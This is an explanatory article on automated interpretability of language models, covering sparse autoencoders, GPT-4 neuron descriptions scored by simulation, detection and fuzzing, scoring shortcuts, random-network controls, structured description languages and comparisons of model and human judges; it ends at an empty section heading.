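# Who checks automated interpretations of AI models, and whether human concepts are enough to state them

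## What automated interpretation produces, and what it means to check it

Automated interpretability is the use of AI models to explain how other AI models work internally. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Developers design the training process, but the network learns its methods from data. In almost all cases, developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers.

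Researchers used to explain what happens inside a model by hand. Now a second model, the explainer, often does this. It receives records of what happened inside the model under study (the subject model) and writes a description in ordinary language. The description may be a label of a few words for one part of the network, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". It may also be an account of how several parts work together on a task, or a paragraph that puts one internal state into words.

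Someone or something has to check whether an automated interpretation is true, because a language model can write a convincing sentence about almost anything. The judge, meaning the person, model or procedure that scores the interpretation, is often another language model. It is also unclear whether words that people made for their own purposes can state what a network computes.

### Activations, neurons, features and circuits

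A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in between for readers without a technical background. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one layer at a time. The numbers at one internal point, such as one layer and one token position, are called an activation. Inside each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. The rest of the layer processes each position separately. Its individual units are called neurons, and each neuron has one activation value per position.

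*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example of a circuit, the subset of a network's components that together carry out one task. In the example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" into the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the score of "Prize". The head and the neuron form the circuit. Nothing else in this network matters for the task, but real circuits are much messier.

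A real neuron often responds to inputs with no evident connection. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) explains that this happens because a model can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Researchers therefore often describe features rather than individual neurons. A feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across the numbers of an activation, that researchers treat as one unit of meaning.

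The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic for an activation x. The SAE first computes f = ReLU(Ex + b), where E is a learned table of weights, b is a learned list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list f is much longer than x, and each entry is the amount of one feature. The SAE then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Df + c, where each column of D is the direction of the corresponding feature and c is another list of offsets. Training pushes x̂ towards x and penalises activity in f, so that typically under 1 per cent of the entries are above zero for any one input. One feature might respond to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another to "freind", "adress" and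 "recieve".

An SAE reconstructs a model's activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even accurate descriptions of every feature would leave out whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct.

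### From a unit to a sentence

The case for automation is mostly that models have too many neurons and features for people to interpret by hand. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, has 307,200 neurons. Google DeepMind (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on two small open models and obtained more than 30 million features. At one minute per feature, one person working full time would need about 250 years to look at them all. Kim and colleagues estimate that studies that check SAE features by hand typically cover around a hundred. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with an open-source pipeline in which language models both write the descriptions and evaluate them.

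Most such pipelines begin by running a large body of text through the subject model and keeping the passages where the unit is most active. (OpenAI's 2023 method used 50,000 passages and kept the top 20, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024).) The explainer reads those passages and proposes what they have in common. The pipeline then tests this explanation on other inputs, and newer systems revise it based on the result.

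Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, use an agent to write, test and revise descriptions of SAE features in Google's Gemma-2 models. For each candidate description, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. It runs them through the subject model, scores the description on seven measures, looks at the weakest scores and proposes a revision. One feature was first labeled "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The topic was right, but the main trigger was informal French. All four revised labels mentioned the French and ranked above the original. For another feature, labels as different as medical research and code with equations kept scoring about equally well, and the agent reported that no single label was adequate.

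Across all features, a revised label came first 64 per cent of the time with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. These percentages overstate the benefit of revision. When four revisions are ranked against one original, as in the French case, a revision would come first 80 per cent of the time by chance if all five labels were equally good. The agent had also seen its scores on the seven measures used to rank the labels. The French feature is more persuasive than the totals because anyone can check it by running French and English text through the model.

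When an explanation fails a test, the explainer may have missed a real pattern, or the SAE may have produced a feature with no pattern to find. Kim and colleagues point out that the usual scores do not distinguish between these two cases.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew a distinction that is central to checking explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it is true of what the network computes. It can be either one without the other, and they thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case.

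An explainer given twenty passages about the Nobel Peace Prize that activate the "Prize" neuron might label it "mentions of famous awards". The label fits every passage but is false, because a sentence about the Oscars would not activate the neuron. The error can't be detected from the twenty passages alone. Similar mistakes happen outside toy examples. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of BERT, an older Google language model, in which human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the top passages came from. They add that people can often find a plausible meaning for an arbitrarily chosen direction. Confirming that a label fits the passages is therefore a weak check, whether a person or a model does it.

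Ground truth, an answer known independently of the explainer, would settle whether an explanation is correct. For a trained network there usually isn't one, because researchers don't already know how the network works, which is why they want an explanation. They can create artificial cases with known answers by setting the weights of a small network by hand, compiling a known program into a network, or constructing a unit with a known trigger. They can then check whether the explainer recovers what they put in. How well success in these cases carries over to networks that learned their own methods is a separate question.

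For everything else, researchers rely on proxies. These rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes. They can also be noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) examined the sources of variation in one common score on a small model. Redrawing the sample of passages accounted for 59 per cent of the variation. The design of the SAE accounted for less than 7 per cent, although such scores are often used to compare SAE designs. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) requires, at a minimum, that any check be able to contradict the claim, which means it has to query the subject model itself.

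Researchers use six main kinds of check.

- Predicting activations: a judge sees only the explanation, predicts where the unit will be active in a text, and earns a score for the match with the real values.
- Comparing with human experts: the explanation stands next to the one that experienced researchers reached for the same component.
- Comparing with answers known by construction: the explainer works on a network or unit whose workings somebody built in.
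- Rebuilding the activation: a second model receives only the text and tries to recover the original numbers, as in a natural language autoencoder, although *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a private code no person can read could pass this test.
- Predicting behaviour after an edit: the explanation implies what the output will be once an input or an internal component changes, and an experimenter makes the change and looks.
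- Proof: a mathematical derivation from the network's weights guarantees a stated level of performance over a stated range of inputs, with the explanation supplying the steps.

### Intervening on a network

Predicting activations tests a description of when a unit is active, but the unit may have no effect on the output, or an unexpected one. Testing its effect requires an intervention, which means changing an activation, a component or an input and measuring how the output changes. The standard technique is activation patching, which replaces one component's output with the value it had on another input.

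In the Nobel example, the experimenter runs the model on "Nobel Peace" and saves every activation. The experimenter then runs it on two random words, which do not lead to "Prize", but overwrites the neuron's output with the saved value. The model now predicts "Prize", so the neuron's output was sufficient for the behaviour. Doing the same with the attention head alone does not produce "Prize", because the word "Peace" is still missing. To test which components are necessary, the experimenter runs the model on "Nobel Peace" and overwrites one component at a time with its value from the random words. Overwriting either the head or the neuron stops the model from predicting "Prize", which shows that both were necessary.

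Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric. A researcher who tried only to restore the behaviour would have missed the head. But breaking it alone would have missed both heads if the network had contained two that could each do the job. Language models can have this kind of redundancy, with backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the main one.

Patching also finds only the components that handle the difference between the two inputs. Swapping activations between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" identifies components that deal with the landmark, while swapping between an English sentence and its Italian version identifies components that register the language. The result holds for those prompts and others like them.

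Patching a single direction and leaving the rest of the component alone can mislead researchers in a subtler way. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can change the output even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. The direction can be a blend of two unrelated directions, one that differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and one that affects the output but normally stays the same. Patching the blend uses the difference in the first direction to change the second, which flips the answer. Other researchers dispute how far this undermines the method, but a successful patch does not prove an explanation by itself.

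### Whose concepts

All of this assumes that the right explanation can be put into words. People think largely in terms of objects, their properties and the relations between them, and human vocabulary reflects this. Training rewards a language model for predicting text, but doesn't require it to use the same categories.

Networks sometimes solve problems differently from people. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify an elephant more by the texture of its hide than by its shape, and a small network that learned a simple kind of arithmetic by a method its investigators understood only in retrospect. In both cases, people could later say what the network was doing. A machine concept is a distinction that a network uses in its computation, whether or not people have a word for it. It is an open question whether some machine concepts are alien, meaning that people could not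 state them in human terms even with effort.

The pipeline is poorly suited to detecting a mismatch. An interpreter looking for what twenty passages have in common will look for something familiar, and the explainer was trained on human writing. Feldhus and Kopf ask whether explainers favour simple labels, such as names of cities, and overlook relations such as subject-verb agreement, but they leave the question to future work. Some SAE features follow a familiar concept with arbitrary exceptions, for instance words that begin with "e", except "elephant". English can state that rule, and the exception may come from the SAE's pressure towards few active features and have little to do with the network. But an explainer would probably write "words beginning with e", and that label would pass any test that didn't include the word "elephant".

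Ordinary language also adds vagueness. Atkinson and Feucht note that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague. They cite Huang and colleagues, who suggested in 2023 that explainers could be trained to write in a stricter dialect of English, but that readers would then need training too, in which case a programming language might work better.

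## Neuron and feature descriptions scored by a second model

OpenAI's interpretability team introduced the most widely used check on automated descriptions in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023). The team used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL and then to score each description. Later researchers made the scoring cheaper, applied it to SAE features, and tested whether a high score is good evidence that a description is true.

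### Explaining, simulating and scoring

The method has three steps. GPT-4 first acts as the explainer. It receives passages in which a neuron was highly active, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes how the team prepared the activations: they set negative values to zero, scaled the rest to run from 0 to 10, and converted them to whole numbers. Next, a separate run of GPT-4, the simulator, receives the description and some new text. It predicts a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token without seeing any real activations. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated activations s:

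r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages of the two lists. The result is 1 when the lists rise and fall in exact proportion, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron's real activations on the five words "They never stop or pause" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. The explainer has described the neuron as responding to "the word 'stop'", so the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both lists average 2. The real activations differ from that average by −2, −2, 6, −2 and 0, and the simulated ones by −2, −2, 8, −2 and −2. Multiplying these differences pair by pair and adding the products gives 60. The squared differences add up to 48 for the first list and 80 for the second. The correlation between the two lists is 60 divided by the square root of 48 × 80, or about 0.97.

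That is a nearly perfect score for a description that leaves out the neuron's weaker response to "pause". A more complete description, "the words 'stop' and 'pause'", could have scored worse. The simulator might have predicted 0, 0, 10, 0 and 10, which correlates with the real activations at only 0.79. Large activations dominate a correlation, so predicting them well matters more than covering everything that activates the neuron. Predicting 10 where the real value was 8 doesn't lower the score either, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged.

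Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored badly. According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were "not very interesting". *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports that the average score was 0.15 and that scores fell in later layers. Descriptions written by human contractors scored higher than GPT-4's but still low, so a better explainer would probably not have been enough to produce high scores. Scores rose slowly as the explainer model got larger and dropped sharply as the model being explained got larger.

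One reason for the low scores is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and no short description fits them. The team therefore searched for directions that were easier to describe. They started from a random direction and alternated between describing it and adjusting it so that its activations better matched the simulated ones. In one layer, neurons averaged 0.147 and the directions found this way averaged 0.718, according to Atkinson and Feucht. But because the search changes the direction to raise the score, the improvement doesn't establish that the network uses these directions.

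Because GPT-4 both wrote and read the descriptions, it could have used wording that predicted activations well but meant nothing to a person. The team checked for this by asking people to compare descriptions, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

The team also had a stricter test, ablation scoring, which it treated as the gold standard. The experimenter replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the subject model's next-token predictions change, then repeats the measurement with the neuron fixed at its average value. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the first change to the second, so a perfect simulation scores 1 and one no better than the constant average scores 0. Ablation scoring took a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy.

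OpenAI acknowledged that the method describes the text that activates a neuron but not how the neuron affects the rest of the model. A neuron that activates on full stops could help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, and the description would be the same. OpenAI also acknowledged that a neuron might represent a concept that people don't understand or have no word for. Such a neuron would presumably get a low score, but so would a neuron that mixes several ordinary concepts or a simple neuron that GPT-4 had described badly, which means a low score is not evidence of an alien concept.

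### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because the simulator has to produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that using token-by-token simulation to score 100,000 features on 100 passages each would cost about $18,700 with Llama 3.1 70B and $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A faster version predicts the numbers for all the tokens at once, but it needs internal probabilities that the providers of leading closed models don't release.

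Detection and fuzzing replace simulation with yes-or-no questions. An SAE feature is inactive on almost every token, so the main thing to predict is whether it is active at all. In detection, the judge reads the description and a set of passages and picks the passages it expects to activate the feature. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens match the description. With Llama, detection costs about $588 per 100,000 features and fuzzing about $676.

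Using passages that don't activate the feature also fixes a weakness of simulation. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, illustrates this weakness with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". (Bills and colleagues had found a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2 XL.) The description "the word 'stop'" has high recall because it covers every passage that activates the feature, but low precision because it also covers passages like "the bus stop". The description "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision because everything it covers activates the feature, but lower recall because it misses "won't stop". If the test consists mainly of activating passages, the broad description does well because the judge rarely sees the passages it wrongly covers.

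A description that names the right word but omits its context can score well on fuzzing, where the judge only has to recognise the marked word, and worse on detection. The usual measure for both is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on activating and non-activating passages, so guessing gives 0.5. Among the examples that Paulo and colleagues print, "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. A description that covered most nouns (proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts) scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing.

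The passages given to the explainer also affect the result. When Paulo and colleagues used only the most strongly activating passages, the descriptions were short and specific but failed on passages where the feature was weakly active. Passages from the whole range of activations led to broader descriptions, some too broad to be informative. A pipeline that uses top passages for both writing and scoring will miss failures on weakly activating passages. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that most human studies also test descriptions only on the inputs that activate a neuron most, which measures recall but not precision.

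Another way to find false positives is to generate the test passages from the description. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a 2023 method by Singh and colleagues in which a language model writes text that fits the description, and the researchers check whether the unit is more active on that text than on unrelated text. Singh and colleagues tested the whole method on artificial units with known triggers, and it recovered the right description 88 per cent of the time. With a lot of added noise, or a restricted collection of passages, it did so about 67 per cent of the time. Atkinson and Feucht suspect both numbers are somewhat inflated, because the passages came from the same dataset as the triggers.

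On 81 descriptions, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, and their scores match human ratings at least about as well. Like simulation, they measure only how well a description identifies the text that activates a feature.

### Scoring a feature's effect on the output

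Some features are hard to describe by their inputs but easy to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6. The feature is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, and the text before those places follows no simple pattern. The explainer would have to reproduce much of the computation Gemma uses to predict these words in order to describe the inputs accurately, but it can describe the effect from the words alone.

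Their intervention score measures this. The researchers let the subject model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once while they change the feature's activation. A separate language model then estimates how probable the description would be given each continuation, and the score is the average difference:

S = average of [log p(description | text with the intervention) − log p(description | normal text)]

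If the changed text is full of words about reputation and the normal text is not, "words associated with reputation" becomes a more probable description and S is positive. An intervention so strong that the model repeats a single word can also get a high score, because any explainer could describe that output. The researchers therefore compare only interventions of equal strength, measured by how much they change the model's predictions.

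Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that look uninterpretable under the usual scores may have a clear function that those scores don't measure. Intervention scores were also higher for real SAE features than for those of a randomly initialised SAE, and higher for real descriptions than for randomly assigned ones.

In a similar test, Puri and colleagues (2025) turn a feature up in one run and off in another, and ask a judge whether the description matches the resulting text. Feldhus and Kopf also list Gur-Arieh and colleagues' *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), which scores descriptions both on the inputs that activate a feature and on the output after steering, which means changing the feature's activation to push the model's text in some direction. These tests are less common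 than the older ones. Feldhus and Kopf see a growing demand for causal tests, but their table of evaluation methods lists ten studies that use correlation with a simulator and three that use interventions on the output.

### Errors in high-scoring descriptions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the OpenAI descriptions directly. It treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all text that refers to a certain concept, and on no other text. The claim can fail through false positives, where text fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron, or false negatives, where text activates the neuron but doesn't fit the description.

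Error rates were high even for the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in. As the "stop" and "pause" example shows, a description can have a high error rate and still have a high correlation.

Their second test was causal. If a neuron carries a concept through the network, changing the neuron's activation should change how the network handles that concept. Huang and colleagues found little or no such effect. This need not conflict with OpenAI's finding that correlation is a reasonable proxy for ablation scoring, because the two tests measure different things. Ablation scoring only requires the simulated activations to be close enough to the real ones to keep the output roughly the same. They can be that close even if the network keeps the concept mainly elsewhere or in many neurons at once. Huang and colleagues tested whether the concept depends on this neuron, which is what most readers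 would take a label such as "the neuron for years" to mean.

### Scores that don't depend on the description

A judge might also score well without using the description at all. Feldhus and Kopf raise this worry about simulation. The simulator is itself an opaque language model, so a high score could reflect its skill at recognising patterns more than the quality of the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found shortcuts of this kind in the test data of several public pipelines.

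The clearest example comes from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with descriptions and scores. For a sample of 500 features from GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests used 17-token passages, cut so that the strongest activation fell in the middle. In 91.3 per cent of the activating passages, that activation was on the ninth token. The ninth token was therefore nearly always marked in activating passages and almost never in the others. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, regardless of the description or the text, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models Neuronpedia used as judges averaged 0.838.

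Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code because Neuronpedia hadn't stored them. If he inferred their placement in the non-activating passages incorrectly, the rule's advantage could be much smaller, since it scores 0.880 with random placement. But another rule, based only on how many tokens are marked, scores 0.969 and doesn't depend on that inference.

OpenAI's data allows a different shortcut. Neurons are rarely active in random text, so the team scored descriptions on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. A predictor can score well on this mixture by identifying the passages that activate a neuron, even if it can't identify the tokens that do. The published files list each neuron's five most activating passages first. Predicting activity on every token of those five passages and no activity elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons.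 GPT-4's simulations, which used the descriptions, averaged 0.160.

None of this proves that the judges took the shortcuts, and GPT-4 never saw the order of OpenAI's files. In the few Neuronpedia passages where the position of the mark suggested the wrong answer, the judges usually answered correctly. Chen also had one model simulate 49 features twice, once on Neuronpedia's passages and once on ordinary text cut at random points. Scores were lower on ordinary text for 44 of the 49 features, but the ranking was similar (rank correlation 0.73). Comparisons between features may therefore still be valid even though the absolute scores mean little.

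The most useful control is to give the judge the wrong description. On the randomly cut text, Jev, the commercial model that Chen tested, averaged 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between features. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. This partly answers Feldhus and Kopf's worry, since a judge that relied only on its ability to recognise patterns would have done about as well with the wrong description. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score that a rule can reach without the description. That seems right, because van der Ben and colleagues found that such scores already vary with the choice of passages.

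### Good scores on untrained networks

Even an accurate description may be about something the network never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the usual pipeline to networks with random weights. These networks can't predict text, so they have no learned mechanism to explain.

The researchers used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the finished model and on several random versions. One version had the weights from before training began. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, in some cases keeping the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input token. In a control, each token received a new random embedding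 every time it appeared, so nothing in the activations consistently identified a word. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features and judged them by fuzzing.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

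The control helps to explain the result. Except in the control, a random network starts from the same embedding whenever it reads the word "colour", and its layers transform that embedding in a consistent way. An SAE can pick out the resulting pattern, and "the word 'colour'" then accurately describes when the feature is active, so the judge is right to give that description a high score. Heap and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the SAE might be faithfully interpreting the simple computation that a random network performs.

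Heap and colleagues used EleutherAI's software, and Chen found that a recent version of it marks non-activating passages in a recognisable way, which gives the judge a shortcut. If their version did the same and their judge relied on the marks, the judge should have scored well on the control too, but it didn't.

A good fuzzing score is evidence that a description fits a feature's activations, but not that the feature came from training or that the network uses it. This matters most when researchers average scores over thousands of features and treat the result as a measure of how well they understand a model, because an untrained network can produce a similar average.

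Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. They measured the entropy of each feature's activity across words, which is low when the activity is concentrated on one word and high when it is spread over many. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks it was lower and didn't rise, a difference the fuzzing score didn't detect.

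Heap and colleagues also cite two studies whose results differ from theirs. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that automated scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, don't necessarily appear rarely in the data. Most words do appear rarely, and SAEs look for patterns that are rarely active. If so, their result depends partly on the data, and researchers in other domains would need to run the random control themselves.

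Intervention scores might do better, because changing a feature in a random network would probably turn one stretch of meaningless text into another, and no description would fit the change. Paulo and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle this, because they randomised the SAE and kept the trained language model.

### Descriptions in a structured language

All of these tests score descriptions in ordinary English, which is often vague. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) built a stricter language of the kind Huang and colleagues had suggested.

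The name comes from regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. The language has three basic elements. A symbol matches an exact string, so `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color". A lexeme matches the forms of a word, such as "colors" and "coloring". A field matches a category of meaning, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue". An explainer can put elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional, or restrict a pattern to a context such as politics, where "Green Party" counts as a match for a colour and "green apple" doesn't. The feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" could be written like this:

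`([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`

This leaves little room for the mistakes in EleutherAI's example, because anyone can see whether the pattern includes "won't".

Boggust and colleagues compared these patterns with two standard kinds of English description on SAE features from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, taking 100 features from each layer. GPT-4o mini wrote and judged all the descriptions. The patterns scored about as well as English overall. The researchers could show statistically that the patterns were no worse than English for all three sets of features when they tested whether text generated from a description activates the feature. They could show this for only one set on detection. However, GPT-4o mini had seen vastly more English, and had learned the pattern language only from a short definition and a few examples in its prompt.

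The patterns were shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for the two kinds of English description. They were also more likely to be identical for features that respond to the same thing, which makes duplicate features easier to find. In a user study, the patterns helped people form accurate ideas of what activates a feature. Researchers can also count the elements in a pattern to estimate how complex a feature is, and track that estimate across layers. This is close to the measure of abstractness that Heap and colleagues wanted. An SAE trained on a random network would presumably produce mostly symbols.

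The language can't express everything English can. It has no modifier for exclusion, so there is no direct way to write the rule "words that begin with 'e', except 'elephant'". An explainer could write the whole rule inside a field, but a field is an English phrase in brackets and can be as vague as any other. The patterns also describe only the text that activates a feature, with no notation for the feature's effect on the output, so the reputation feature would be as hard to describe as before.

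Boggust and colleagues chose the language's elements by looking through thousands of features by hand. They added an element when they noticed a recurring pattern it would capture, as long as the language stayed easy to understand, and stopped when the language could describe every feature they had examined. A distinction that nobody on the team recognised would not have led to a new element.

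## Whether model judges agree with human judges

Simulation, detection and fuzzing test an explanation by comparing a judge's predictions with real activations. Many researchers instead ask a language model to rate how good the explanation is. There is no right answer to check such a rating against, so researchers usually check whether people give similar ratings.

Three groups of researchers compared model judges with human judges in 2026. Their judges rated explanations of predictions by small models trained on tables of data, language models' justifications of their own answers, and lists of the visual features behind an image label. None of the groups worked with descriptions of neurons, features or circuits, so we can't tell from their correlations how well a judge would do on accounts of a network's internals. But some of the reasons for agreement and disagreement apply there too.

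### How XAI-Arena collects ratings

In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate explanations on a large scale. They trained four types of model, from logistic regression to a small neural network, on tasks such as predicting whether a telephone customer will leave. They then explained the models with five standard methods. SHAP and LIME score each input feature's contribution to one prediction. DiCE lists changes to the input that would reverse the prediction. Partial dependence plots show how predictions change as one feature varies, and permutation importance measures how much accuracy a model loses when one feature's values are randomly shuffled.

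In one case, a logistic regression model predicted a 90.4 per cent probability that a customer would stay. DiCE produced three altered versions of this customer that the model predicted would leave. One had total charges of 8,106.62 instead of 221.35, had online backup, and lacked device protection.

The judge, GPT-5.4, read each explanation along with a description of the task, the dataset, the type of model and the explanation method. For explanations of single predictions, it also saw the prediction and some of the input. The prompt told it to answer as a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user with no technical background. It then gave ratings from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions:

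- simplicity
- clarity
- task adequacy (whether the explanation contains enough information to judge the prediction)
- trust calibration (whether it helps the reader trust the model neither too much nor too little)
- actionability (whether it helps the reader decide what to do)
- transparency (how clearly it reveals the model's inner workings)
- faithfulness (how closely it reflects the model's real reasoning)
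- interpretability (how understandable it is overall)

This produced 17,252 records with 138,016 ratings. Textual explanations averaged 5.70 for clarity but only 3.03 for transparency and 2.89 for actionability. The assigned role made a large difference to the ratings. GPT-5.4 rated simplicity 1.84 points lower as an end user than as a developer.

### Agreeing about questions and agreeing about explanations

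Forty-eight people recruited online each rated six explanations of a single customer case. The main analysis used the four text-only explanations, which came from applying both DiCE and SHAP to a neural network and to a set of boosted decision trees. It compared the average human rating with GPT-5.4's average rating for each explanation on each of eight dimensions, giving 32 pairs. The rank correlation was 0.693, which Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues describe as a strong association.

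That number combines two kinds of agreement. People and the judge may agree about which explanation is better. They may also agree that all the explanations are clear and that none of them helps much with a decision. Agreement of the second kind is enough to produce a high correlation, as an invented example with two explanations shows:

| | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of explanation A | 6 | 5 |
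| Clarity of explanation B | 5 | 6 |
| Actionability of explanation A | 3 | 2 |
| Actionability of explanation B | 2 | 3 |

The human judges prefer A on both clarity and actionability, while the model judge prefers B on both. The rank correlation over the four pairs of ratings is still 0.6, because the humans and the model all rated clarity higher than actionability.

We have to look at each dimension separately to find out whether a judge can choose between explanations. In XAI-Arena, the correlation between GPT-5.4 and the human participants was 1.000 for simplicity and for transparency, 0.800 for faithfulness, 0.389 for clarity and −0.894 for actionability, where GPT-5.4 ranked the explanations in almost the opposite order from the participants. But each correlation comes from only four explanations. Two random rankings of four items have a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six, so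 the result for faithfulness is weak evidence. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call the separate correlations exploratory. They also averaged over all participants and all four roles, so the correlations don't show whether GPT-5.4 rates explanations as real managers or real developers would.

Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, made a larger comparison and calculated a correlation for each measure from the start. They gave four multimodal models a few labelled photographs, for example of flower species or dog breeds, and asked them to classify a new photograph and explain the choice. The explanations came in four formats, from ordinary sentences to axioms in description logic, a formal language for defining categories. GPT-5 Thinking Mini scored them from 1 to 5 on nine measures. Three researchers used the same instructions to score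 a sample of 192 explanations, with two researchers scoring each one.

| Measure | Rank correlation between judge and people |
|---|---|
| Mentions all the important things in the image | 0.741 |
| Readable for non-experts | 0.732 |
| Follows the required format | 0.729 |
| Names features that separate the chosen class from the others | 0.656 |
| Logically coherent | 0.624 |
| Specific | 0.607 |
| Concise | 0.498 |
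| Free of hallucination | 0.376 |
| Counts things correctly | 0.234 |

Six of the nine correlations are above 0.60, the level that Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues treat as substantial agreement. This is much better evidence than 32 averages from four explanations, but some of the agreement may again come from easy distinctions. The judge gave the logical axioms an average of 2.91 for following the format and 2.72 for coherence, while ordinary sentences got 4.68 and 4.74. If the researchers also gave the axioms low scores because most were malformed, that alone would raise the correlation, even if they and the judge disagreed about which of two well-formed explanations was better.

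Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute the low correlations for conciseness and hallucination to a ceiling effect. Most explanations scored close to 5, which left little variation to rank. That is a fair statistical point. But if most explanations contain no false claims, a judge used as a check mainly needs to find the few that do, and a correlation of 0.376 gives little reason to think it can.

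The judge also had less information than the researchers. It was given the new photograph but not the labelled ones, so it couldn't check a claim such as "unlike the other examples, this flower has broader petals". The researchers could open the labelled photographs and see on screen whether the classification was correct. In a separate test, a Qwen model scored the same explanations with and without the labelled photographs. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.427 for hallucination, compared with 0.827 for readability. But the correlation was even lower for conciseness (0.316), which a judge can assess without the photographs, so missing evidence can't be the only reason the scores changed.

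### Agreement between model judges

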